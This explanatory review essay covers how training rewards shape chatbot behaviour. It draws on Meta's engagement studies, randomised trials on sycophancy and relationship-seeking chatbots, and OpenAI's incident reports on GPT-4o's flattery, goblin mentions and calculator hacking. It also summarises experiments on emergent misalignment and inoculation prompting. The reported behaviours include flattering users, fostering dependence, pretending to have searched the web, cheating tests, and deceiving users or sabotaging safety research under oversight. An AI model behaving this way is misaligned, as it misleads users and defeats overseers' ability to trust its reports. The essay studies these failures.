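Another group at Meta relied less directly on users' reactions. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team's stated goal was to increase engagement, but the main reward came from trained annotators who compared replies. The team also built classifiers to predict users' behaviour. It used two of them, which predicted a thumbs-up or a further message within ten minutes, to help choose examples for the model to imitate, but judged these classifiers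 unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning.

Nie and colleagues give several reasons. Users tend to skip a chatbot's clarifying questions and give a thumbs-up to the final answer, so the classifier scores a long answer above a useful question. Users also react at the end of conversations, where thanks and good-night wishes are common. Nie and colleagues connect this bias with the sycophancy OpenAI had reported in ChatGPT. These two biases could explain why the heart-trained chatbot asked fewer questions and said more goodbyes. Some uses, such as romantic role-play and image requests, also attract different proportions of positive and negative reactions, so a classifier can do well by identifying the use instead of the quality of the reply. Its scores may also reflect a user's good mood earlier in the conversation.

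The team tested each of its eight public versions on users for seven days, and seven versions increased engagement. *Breadth* measures how regularly the average user engaged during the week, and *depth* measures how much people engaged if they engaged at all. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Depth can rise because a new version drives away casual users, who then drop out of the average. A gain in depth is therefore more convincing when breadth rises too, as it did in the successful versions.

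The exception, version 12, was a case of over-optimisation in a live product. On prompts from real users, the reward model rated its replies higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons, above the usual 50–65%. Yet depth fell by 2.9% and breadth barely changed. On prompts from internal testers, the new version was rated higher only 43.7% of the time, which might have warned the team. Emoji use had also risen sharply. Afterwards, the team tried to keep the share of comparisons in which the reward model rated a new version higher below 65%.

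In this case, users' behaviour exposed a fault that the reward model had missed. But engagement was both the goal and the measure of success, so the same method could not detect a version that held people's attention without benefiting them. Across the 15 versions, the share of replies with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60%, which could mean that replies became kinder or more flattering.

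### Advice that takes the user's side

Researchers can directly test whether the behaviour users approve of also benefits them by controlling how an agent behaves and randomly assigning people to different versions. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute in which online commenters had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns.

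The endorsing replies raised people's sense of being in the right by 2.04 and 1.53 points on a seven-point scale in the imagined disputes, and by 1.04 points in the real ones. They lowered people's willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship by 1.45, 1.03 and 0.49 points, respectively. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those who had received endorsing replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. Yet people rated the endorsing replies 9–15% higher in quality, and in the live chat they were 13% more willing to consult the chatbot again. Training a chatbot on those ratings would reward replies that made people less willing to apologise.

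The flattering chatbot's effect on people's judgement did not change when it used a warm, human-like style or when people were told that a person had written the reply. Changing the agent's tone or labelling it as an AI is therefore unlikely to solve the problem. The effect was stronger among people who thought the adviser was objective, and participants often described the flattering chatbot as fair or honest.

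The main weakness is that the experiments compared endorsement with disapproval, so they cannot separate the effect of telling people they are right from the effect of telling them they are wrong. Cheng and colleagues explain that people often read neutral replies as approval, so a neutral comparison is hard to construct. In the live chats, nobody knew who had really been at fault, so some participants may have been right to feel more confident. Participants stated their intentions immediately afterwards, and the researchers did not check whether anyone later apologised.

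### Three weeks of agreement

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, included a neutral chatbot and followed people for longer. They randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it, such as relationships and everyday habits, every other day for three weeks.

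People felt better after talking to the sycophantic chatbot than to the neutral one, and found it more helpful. They felt increasingly understood by it over the three weeks, although it kept no memory of earlier conversations. But they were less satisfied with their real-life social interactions, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale against 5.70 in the neutral group, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. If the ratings are roughly normal, a randomly chosen person from the sycophantic group would be less satisfied than one from the neutral group about 56% of the time. The researchers had planned this measure as exploratory, so the result needs repeating. They found no significant difference in time spent with others, in intellectual humility, or in how well people felt understood by those around them.

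The chatbot may have lowered satisfaction by making friends and family look worse in comparison. People in the neutral group felt better understood by the people in their lives than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points. In the sycophantic group the gap was only 0.13 points, and this narrowing statistically accounted for about 41% of the fall in satisfaction. This does not prove that the comparison caused the fall, because the researchers controlled which chatbot people used but not how they felt about it. A one-conversation experiment with 592 people also fits this explanation. After talking to the sycophantic chatbot, people expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand (0.18 standard deviations) and felt less need to discuss the matter further (0.26 standard deviations).

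In a further study of 1,099 people, one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make them blame the other person in a quarrel more, or consider that person's view less, than a neutral conversation did. Blame is not the same as willingness to apologise, so this result and those of the earlier experiments can both be right. But much of the difference Cheng and colleagues found could have come from the criticism in the comparison replies.

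Ibrahim and colleagues also let 500 people try all three styles without labels and choose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic chatbot, mostly because they felt it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. Those who preferred the challenging one tended to say it gave the most objective advice. A reward based on such choices would favour the sycophantic style for everyone, including the 45% who chose another style.

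### Four weeks with a chatbot that seeks a relationship

An agent can also win approval by acting like a friend. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied this behaviour in Llama 3.1 70B with a *steering vector*, a pattern that researchers add to a network's internal activity to strengthen a trait or subtract to weaken it. Adding the vector made the model more personal, with humour, displays of emotion and claims of lived experience, while subtracting it made the model more formal and distant. They used five strengths from −1 to +1, where 0 left the model unchanged.

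The trial assigned 2,028 British adults to these versions for four weeks, and each participant had a five-to-ten-minute conversation every weekday. Some participants discussed personal and emotional matters, and others discussed government policy. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because ratings had fallen for the relationship-seeking versions and risen for the relationship-avoiding ones. People rated both kinds about equally helpful.

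People with relationship-seeking versions showed more signs of attachment. They felt sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on average, and the difference widened slightly over the month. Most of the increase came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Those with relationship-seeking versions also intended more strongly to seek AI companionship in future, by 5.8 points. Their mood after a conversation was 2.5 points better, but this benefit shrank over time.

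After the month, Kirk and colleagues found no difference in emotional health (0.00 standard deviations, 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.05) or in social health (0.04, from −0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out all but small average effects. People who had discussed emotional matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who had discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations.

An average can hide harm to a few people, as it did in the experiment with simulated users who were easy to manipulate. Kirk and colleagues therefore looked at individuals, and found that 23% of participants liked their chatbot less over time while becoming sadder to leave it. They estimate that relationship-seeking behaviour led to one additional case of this pattern for every 23 people exposed to the behaviour. The estimate is uncertain because it is based on trends in only a few weekly ratings per person,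 and the pattern is only a possible sign of dependence.

For a developer, the timing of the ratings matters most. The relationship-seeking versions' lead in first-session ratings was almost three times their lead a month later. Training on ratings would not have increased the behaviour indefinitely, because people preferred a moderate strength of about 0.5 and reacted against the maximum. But the typical model released in 2025 was at about 0.28, so a developer who followed users' first impressions would still have reason to make the model more relationship-seeking.

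### What a month leaves open

If both engagement trends had continued linearly, the relationship-seeking versions would have lost their lead after about twelve more weekday sessions. The trial ended too early to show whether that happens, or whether the attachment fades once the novelty has gone. Han and colleagues' retention analysis covered two weeks, and Nie and colleagues' product tests lasted one week.

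Kirk and colleagues mainly compared chatbots with each other, so finding no difference in health does not mean that talking to either kind every weekday is harmless or useful. They also compared their participants with people who had used a chatbot only once, but did not assign people to those groups at random. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) is better suited to testing whether regular use helps or harms, because it randomly assigned people either to chat with Replika, a companion app, or to play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Another four-week trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), followed 981 people through more than 300,000 messages. It measured emotional dependence and problematic use as well as loneliness, so it could detect users who felt no lonelier but had trouble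 stopping.

Participants in such trials also talk to a chatbot because researchers asked them to, on a schedule and often on a set topic. About two-thirds of Kirk and colleagues' participants had not used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year. Someone who talks to a chatbot every night after a bereavement may respond differently, and may take much longer than a month to find out whether it helped.

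## What developers' incident reports show

When a released chatbot misbehaves, usually only its developer can find out why, because only the developer has the reward signals, the training data and the users' conversations. OpenAI has published accounts of several such investigations, including ones into a few days of flattery in 2025, frequent mentions of goblins across several models, and pretended web searches. These accounts are direct evidence that flawed rewards affect agents used by hundreds of millions of people, but weaker evidence about which reward caused which behaviour.

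### A few days of flattery

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and finished the next day. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, OpenAI edited the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

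In its fuller account, published on 2 May, OpenAI says the update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It thinks the thumbs ratings probably added to the problem, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. It also saw memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that memory did so in general. It did not disclose what the primary signal measured or how much weight each signal had.

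Changes that pass tests separately can still fail when combined. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank reply 0.3 higher than a flattering one, and two new signals each score the flattering reply 0.2 higher. The frank reply still leads by 0.1 if either new signal is added alone, but the flattering reply leads by 0.1 if both are added. If the reference model gives the two replies equally often, the best policy at β = 0.1 gives the frank reply 73% of the time with one new signal and 27% of the time with both. The real update was messier because it also included memory and fresher data, which are not reward signals.

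OpenAI's two accounts differ on what was new. In the first, OpenAI says it already used thumbs ratings to teach its models, and that this time it "focused too much on short-term feedback". In the second, it describes the thumbs signal as an addition. Both can be true, because a developer can use ratings without making them a direct reward. Nie and colleagues at Meta, for example, used predicted thumbs-up ratings to choose examples for imitation but kept them out of reinforcement learning. OpenAI did not explain in either account how it had used the ratings before April.

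OpenAI's tests before release gave little warning. Its *offline evaluations*, which score a model on prepared sets of messages, generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small A/B test also went well. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, users' choices between two replies, and usage patterns. A model that has learned to earn a thumbs-up will tend to do well on these whether or not its advice is sound.

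Some of the expert testers who chat with each new model before release said this one "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI released the update anyway because users in the A/B test had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. The testers were right, but one case cannot show how much weight to give such hunches. OpenAI would also have to report how often its testers doubted updates that turned out fine.

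Afterwards, the company promised to treat faults in personality, reliability and honesty as reasons to block a release, even if A/B results look good and nobody can measure the fault exactly. It also promised tests for sycophancy, an optional trial phase for volunteers, and release notes that list known limitations. In its first account, it said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. The company did not say whether it had kept the thumbs signal. The rollback undid every change at once, so it confirmed that the update was at fault but not which part was responsible.

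### How goblins got into ChatGPT

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher had come across a few goblins and gremlins in its metaphors and asked colleagues to include those words in the check. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The company did not find these increases especially alarming at the time.

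The creatures became much more noticeable a few months later, with GPT-5.4. Many appeared in conversations with users who had selected "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT offered. The Nerdy system prompt included instructions to use playful language and enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy replies made up 2.5% of ChatGPT replies but contained 66.7% of goblin mentions.

These two percentages imply that Nerdy replies mentioned goblins at about 78 times the rate of all other replies (66.7/2.5 divided by 33.3/97.5). As OpenAI points out, a general fashion for goblins on the internet would have affected ChatGPT more evenly. But the ratio does not measure the effect of the reward alone, because the Nerdy prompt also invited whimsical language, and people who choose a nerdy personality may talk more about fantasy games.

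To look for a cause in training, OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare replies to the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets, it tended to score replies with either word higher than replies without them.

OpenAI did not give the number of datasets, but a share of 76.2% requires at least 21 (16 out of 21). If goblins had no effect on the reward and each dataset were like a coin toss, 16 or more out of 21 would favour goblins about 1.3% of the time. However, OpenAI was searching through its reward signals for a suspicious one. Among 20 signals that goblins did not affect, the chance that at least one would look this suspicious is nearly one in four. Coincidence is still unlikely, because the signal that stood out belonged to the personality that produced most of the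 goblins.

The extra reward need not have been large. In the formula for the best policy, an extra reward of d multiplies a rare word's frequency by about exp(d/β). A 175% rise is a multiplier of 2.75, which requires an extra reward of only about 0.1 if β = 0.1. OpenAI published neither the size of the extra reward nor β, so outsiders cannot check whether the flaw was big enough to explain the whole rise.

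The Nerdy reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, yet the model also mentioned goblins more often without that prompt. OpenAI tracked both rates during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion. Suppose both tripled, from 80 to 240 mentions per 100,000 Nerdy replies and from 1 to 3 per 100,000 other replies. Because other replies are 39 times as common, they would then contain about a third of all goblin mentions. OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread from Nerdy training to the rest of the model's behaviour. Researchers have also studied this kind of spread in controlled experiments.

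Reusing model replies as training data reinforced the habit. Developers may take some of the many replies a model writes during reinforcement learning and later use them as examples for imitation. Once the Nerdy reward had made goblins more frequent, more of these examples mentioned them, and training on the examples made the word even more likely. OpenAI found many goblins and gremlins in the imitation data for GPT-5.5. References to raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

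In mid-March 2026, OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality, and creature words became less common in GPT-5.4's replies. The company also removed the faulty reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It never had a Nerdy setting, yet it still mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did without the Nerdy prompt, so the behavior no longer depended on the prompt that had accompanied the reward.

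OpenAI therefore added an instruction for GPT-5.5 in Codex. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which forbids mentioning goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request. The instruction suppresses the habit without removing it from the model, and OpenAI published a command for users who want to switch it off. To test the repair properly, OpenAI would need to measure a model trained from the start without the faulty signal, and it gave no such measurements.

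### A calculator disguised as a search

GPT-5.1 Thinking, a version of GPT-5.1 that reasons before it answers, also had a new habit that OpenAI calls *calculator hacking*. If a user asked for 17% of $43,250, for instance, the model might use its web-browsing tool to do the arithmetic and then behave as though it had searched the web. The answer may well be right, but the user gets a false idea of where it came from. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), which covers four GPT-5 models, reports a higher rate for calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 than for any other misaligned behaviour.

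OpenAI classifies the habit as reward hacking. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, write that the model had learned to invoke search superficially. This could happen if a reward favoured replies that used the search tool, regardless of what the model used it for. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), a safety report published with that model, appears to describe the same habit, which it labels as using a calculator tool "to Avoid Citations". That label suggests a different incentive, to get around a demand for sources. The two incentives would need different fixes, but none of these publications describes the faulty reward in enough detail to show which one applied.

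In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues found calculator hacking in two later models, at rates of 11.0 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.2 and 35.2 per 100,000 (about one in 2,800) for GPT-5.4. The rate more than tripled even though OpenAI knew about the fault and tested for it before releasing GPT-5.4. Before looking at the real figures, the team had committed to a forecast of only 1.7 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4. They attribute most of this error to differences between their simulation and the live product.

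OpenAI later replayed older ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.1 writing the last reply, and concluded that an automated audit of these replies would have caught the habit before release. Outsiders can also check for it. Sheahan and Carroll saw the habit at a similar rate when they gave GPT-5.1 about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. With such a check, outsiders can confirm that a model misbehaves, but they can't identify the reward responsible.

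### A reversed sign and a taste for copying

The clearest link between a reward and a behaviour comes from a much older bug, the reversed reward sign in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). The model, a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 rather than a chatbot, continued short book extracts in a style the researchers had set, either cheerful or vividly descriptive. Human raters picked the best of four continuations based only on style, so the researchers relied on the KL penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

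The training objective explains why the model kept writing fluent English that was as bad as possible by the original standard. Training was meant to maximise r − β log(π/π_ref), where the second term is a penalty for moving away from ordinary English. Reversing the whole expression would have rewarded the model for moving away. But the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so presumably the two reversals cancelled out for that term, and the model in effect maximised −r − β log(π/π_ref). The researchers found the error in the code and its result follows from the formula, so the cause does not have to be inferred from usage statistics.

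The same researchers also trained models to summarise online posts and news articles, and the models learned to copy. They copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for posts and 98% for news. The researchers could not fully explain this failure, even though they had all the data. Raters nevertheless preferred these summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles.

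One possible explanation is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate, and raters had instructions to penalise errors but not copying. The researchers checked 30 summaries of each type and found 26 of one and 29 of the other accurate, far more than for models that paraphrased. But this does not explain why raters preferred copied sentences to human summaries. The researchers suspected that some raters were mainly checking whether a summary matched the source word for word, because this was quick. Raters also slightly preferred a summary that repeated the source's first three sentences to the trained model's summary.

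If the first explanation is right, the instructions were incomplete, and a developer could add a penalty for copying. If the second is right, the raters were not doing the task the researchers intended, and the developer would need to check their work more closely. Both flaws produce the same scores and behaviour, so the developer cannot tell them apart by looking at the model alone.

### A failure that came from a prompt

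Some notorious chatbot failures have documented causes other than the reward. On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began answering unrelated questions on the social network X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* gives the example of someone who asked about a baseball player's salary and got a discussion of attacks on white farmers. The remarks stopped within hours.

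xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The change had bypassed the company's usual review, according to the statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). xAI promised further checks and, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reported, said it would publish its system prompts so that the public could comment on every change. A published prompt is something outsiders can read and try out for themselves. They have no comparable way to examine a reward signal that a company used months earlier in training.

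The Grok episode looks like the result of a prompt, because a single subject turned up everywhere and then disappeared abruptly. The goblins built up over several models and continued after the prompt that had encouraged them was gone. But a flawed reward can also produce behavior that starts and stops suddenly. GPT-4o's flattery came and went within days because users received a newly trained model all at once and then got the old one back. Reducing a behavior by editing the prompt doesn't prove that the prompt caused it, either. OpenAI's emergency prompt edit reduced much of the flattery, even though the company traced the problem to training.

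### Tying a behaviour to a reward

A developer could find out whether a reward caused a behavior by training the same model with and without that reward. Han and colleagues at Meta did something close to this when they compared three weights on the reward for heart reactions, so their evidence that it caused the unwanted goodbyes is fairly strong. OpenAI's accounts of GPT-4o, the goblins and calculator hacking include no such comparison.

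The goblin investigation comes closest to showing that a reward caused the behaviour. The habit was concentrated in the setting where the suspected reward applied, the reward favoured it on matched replies, and it grew during training. Any one of these findings could have another explanation, but it is hard to think of one that explains all three. For GPT-4o, the published evidence is mainly the timing and OpenAI's own judgement, which it called an early assessment. Outsiders also know less about how much the thumbs signal mattered compared with the other changes, because OpenAI did not publish results for versions of the update that left out some of them.

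Comparing a new model with its predecessor can mislead, because users change what they ask about. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour from week to week. For a typical category, the rate varied more while one model was in use than between that model and the next. OpenAI also edited system prompts during these periods, so changes in users' requests were not the only cause. A 52% rise in mentions of gremlins might therefore reflect a popular new game or television series. A 175% rise in mentions of goblins is harder to explain that way, especially given OpenAI's later findings.

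### Rises without rates

It is also hard to tell from a percentage rise how often users saw the behaviour. A 175% rise could mean going from 2 to 5.5 goblin mentions per 100,000 replies, or per 100 replies. After the rise, someone who received 20 replies a day would see a mention about every two and a half years in the first case and about once a day in the second. OpenAI did not state in the text of its goblin report which is closer to the actual rate. For GPT-4o, OpenAI gave no figures on how often the updated model flattered people.

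Companies can publish such rates, as Williams and colleagues did for ChatGPT's Thinking models. The table gives some of their figures, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Claiming first-hand experiences, possessions or contacts | 49.0 | 34.5 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 17.6 |
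| Encouraging harmful emotional dependence | 12.6 | 32.1 |
| Using the browser as a calculator | 11.0 | 35.2 |

About one in 2,900 GPT-5.4 replies falsely claimed human experiences, such as owning a cat. This suggests that such claims have become rare in a general assistant, but the data exclude companion apps, where they are probably more common. Encouragement of emotional dependence was also rare, but it rose about two and a half times from one model to the next. Williams and colleagues do not link this rise to any reward, since they aimed to forecast misbehaviour rather than explain it.

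These rates depend on another language model, GPT-5 Thinking, which graded the replies. If it missed subtle encouragement of dependence, the rates for both models would be too low, and if it was sensitive to a change in style, it could produce a false rise. The sample also excluded business accounts, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models.

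### Which failures become public

Companies choose which failures to describe. Users already knew about GPT-4o's flattery when OpenAI explained it, the goblins were mostly harmless and funny, and calculator hacking helped demonstrate a new testing method. A more embarrassing fault that nobody outside the company had noticed would be less likely to appear in a public report. For the same reason, the number of reports from OpenAI does not show that its rewards are worse than those of other companies, which may have published less.

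Outside review can make a company's account more credible. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines OpenAI's account of a training error that exposed models' private reasoning to grading. The reviewer found OpenAI's evidence largely but not entirely reassuring.

The published cases are also skewed towards faults that are easy to spot. OpenAI could count the word "goblin" in training data, scored replies and live use, but no single word identifies flattery. Flattery became obvious in April 2025 because it increased sharply in a single update. If each new model had agreed with users only slightly more often than the last, the change might have gone unnoticed.

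## Experiments on how far a rewarded habit spreads

At OpenAI, the habit of mentioning goblins spread from the personality in which it was rewarded to replies without that personality. Experimenters have since measured such spread directly by training a model in one narrow setting and testing it in others. They make three kinds of claim. The weakest is that a choice of words or language spreads. The next is that a manner spreads, such as agreeing with the user. The strongest is that a model which learns to cheat or give harmful answers in one setting becomes more likely to deceive and harm people in general. The evidence for this last claim varies most from model to model.

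### Why a habit leaves the setting that rewarded it

A language model uses the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts, in every conversation. As a great simplification, suppose that the log-odds of a flattering reply are g + c, where g applies in all conversations and c only in the rewarded setting. Increasing g or c has the same effect on the reward in that setting, so training increases both by the same amount. If flattery starts at 1% of replies everywhere and training adds 4 to its log-odds in the rewarded setting, it rises to 36% there. The increase in g accounts for 2 of those 4, so flattery also rises to about 7% everywhere else. Training at the same time on non-flattering replies in other settings would push g back down and leave c high.

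Real networks do not divide the change so neatly. What spreads probably depends on which behaviors appeared together in the text the model first learned from. In most human writing, someone who secretly puts flaws in a customer's software would lie about other things too. A model can therefore fit examples of this sabotage by becoming more like that kind of person, rather than learning a rule only about software.

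An experiment that didn't train the model supports this idea. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) put eight pieces of bad advice in a model's prompt and then asked unrelated questions. When the prompt presented risky financial advice as demonstrations, 32.4% of the scored answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile to people. When it presented the same advice as documents, 0.7% were. For advice on dangerous sports, the figures were 33.8% and 1.0%. Reading bad advice evidently affected the model much less than having it as an example of how to answer.

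### Languages and manners

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 to imitate Spanish, all-capitals answers to short maths problems. Nothing in the training data limited these habits to maths, and the model also used Spanish and capitals in general conversation. When half of the training answers were in Spanish and half in French, it replied to unrelated messages in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%.

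An experiment on manners by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) is relevant to chatbot developers. *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same main title, describes how they trained a small model, Gemma 2B Instruct, on maths problems to which the user had already proposed a solution. The model learned to praise the user, confirm the solution and then work through the problem. The user was right in every training example, so none of this agreement was sycophantic. Yet the trained model also confirmed wrong solutions, including on kinds of problem it had not been trained on.

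The opposite manner can spread too. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) found models that rejected true facts, and traced the habit to training examples in which a model rejects false claims. Removing those examples, or adding others in which the model accepts true statements, reduced the problem. Together with the warmth training described earlier, which also made models agree more with false beliefs, these results are good evidence that manners spread. However, all of them come from training by imitation, so they do not show how far a reward of ordinary size would spread the same habit.

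### From insecure code to bad advice about everything

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on programming requests answered with insecure code and no warning. They then asked the model eight open questions unrelated to programming, such as how to make a quick buck. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that about 20% of the answers were misaligned. The model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, none of which appeared in its training data.

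Two control datasets helped isolate the cause. In one, the assistant answered the same requests with secure code. In the other, it gave the same insecure code, but the user had requested insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class on security. Neither produced broad misconduct in the original tests. Since the second control contained the same flawed code, the misconduct apparently depended on the assistant giving it to someone who didn't know it was insecure.

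Dubiński and colleagues later qualified that conclusion by repeating the second control with GPT-4.1 and wording the test questions like its training prompts, as requests for class materials. The rate of misaligned answers rose from near zero to 7.1%, though for GPT-4o it reached only 0.3%. The original insecure-code model's rate had also risen, from 20% to 65%, when the questions contained cues about code. So even broad misconduct depends heavily on how closely a message resembles the training data.

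Taylor and colleagues (2025) asked whether the examples need to be harmful. For *School of Reward Hacks*, they collected examples of an assistant exploiting the way its work would be scored on harmless tasks. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on this dataset and found broad misconduct, which did not appear after training on a closely matched dataset without the exploits. They found the same pattern with a dataset in which the assistant only states odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, but not with popular tastes. The effect of odd tastes is hard to explain if the model generalises from malice in its examples. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model still treats the data as a sign of malice, but this is a guess.

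### Cheating under reinforcement learning

In all these experiments, the model imitated replies that researchers had chosen. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025) instead used reinforcement learning on coding tasks from the company's own training. The team had first added documents about ways to cheat on such tasks to the model's training text. Models that learned to cheat also began to cooperate with malicious users, sabotage safety research and behave deceptively under oversight. Further safety training on ordinary chats removed the misconduct from chat-like tests, but according to Dubiński and colleagues, up to 70% of it remained in tests where the model used tools to carry out tasks.

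Attempts to repeat this outside Anthropic have had mixed results. At the UK AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters, all of which learned to cheat consistently, and reported the work in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* summarises their results as showing misconduct elsewhere in some tests, but not reliably across models or runs.

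Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a clearer effect in Llama-3.3-70B. They gave the model 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong test cases, and a prompt that hinted at ways to pass without solving the problem, such as ending the program before any test could run. In most runs the model learned to cheat, and by the end it did so almost every time. As the cheating began, its score rose on ten measures of misconduct, such as deceiving users and helping with misuse. The score did not rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat, or when it was trained on a version of the tasks with the loopholes closed. Learning to cheat, rather than reinforcement learning in general, therefore probably caused the change.

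### Telling the model that the shortcut is allowed

*Inoculation prompting* adds an instruction during training that asks for or permits the unwanted behaviour. Developers remove the instruction before people use the model. In their language experiment, Tan and colleagues added "You always speak in Spanish" to every training prompt. The model then answered general messages in English but still often used capitals.

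The simplified model above suggests why this works. Suppose that training raises the share of replies that use a shortcut from 1% to 99%. The shortcut's log-odds rise by 9.2, and if half of that increase carries over to other settings, its share there rises from 1% to 50%. If an instruction already makes the shortcut 90% likely before training, the log-odds need to rise by only 2.4, and the share in other settings ends at about 3%. Tan and colleagues give much the same explanation, which is that the instruction makes the examples less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change as a whole.

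Wichers and colleagues tested the explanation by measuring how strongly each instruction produced the unwanted behaviour before training. In four of five cases, instructions that produced more of the behaviour tended to work better as inoculations, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. In the fifth, none of the instructions had any effect on the model before training, yet several worked well as inoculations, so the explanation is incomplete.

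To reduce emergent misalignment, Tan and colleagues used the same instruction, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", with all three of their datasets. It almost eliminated the broad misconduct, while the model still learned to write insecure code or state odd tastes. For insecure code, a longer instruction that told the model its code often contained a subtle error also worked, but a closely matched one that mentioned no error did not. In Anthropic's reinforcement learning experiment, inoculation reduced the spread by 75–90%, so a model that would otherwise misbehave in 20% of tests would do so in 2–5%. Dubiński and colleagues report that Anthropic has begun to use the method in training Claude.

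Independent results again differ. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, models trained with an instruction that called cheating acceptable still cheated, but they scored about the same on misconduct as models that had never learned to cheat. Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from inoculation, but they said their low rates of misconduct and wide error bars made it hard to conclude much about the method. Low rates are a problem because inoculation can't reduce misconduct much if models rarely misbehave without it.

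How well inoculation reduces sycophancy depends on small details of wording. Wichers and colleagues reduced their maths model's agreement with wrong solutions by telling it during training, "Behave as if the above solution is correct." Replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the instruction much less effective. Instructions to praise the user reduced later praise but mostly left agreement with mistakes unchanged or increased it. A developer who inoculates against a gushing tone may therefore still have an agent that agrees with users' mistakes.

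The unwanted behaviour can also return when a later prompt resembles the training instruction. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction that asked for wrong answers. The inoculated model showed almost no broad misconduct when the prompt contained no instruction, but 21.6% of its answers to the eight open questions were misaligned when the training instruction was restored. The rate was 11.6% when GPT-4.1 itself had written the training answers, as it would in reinforcement learning. In another experiment, instructions with the opposite meaning also brought the unwanted behaviour back.

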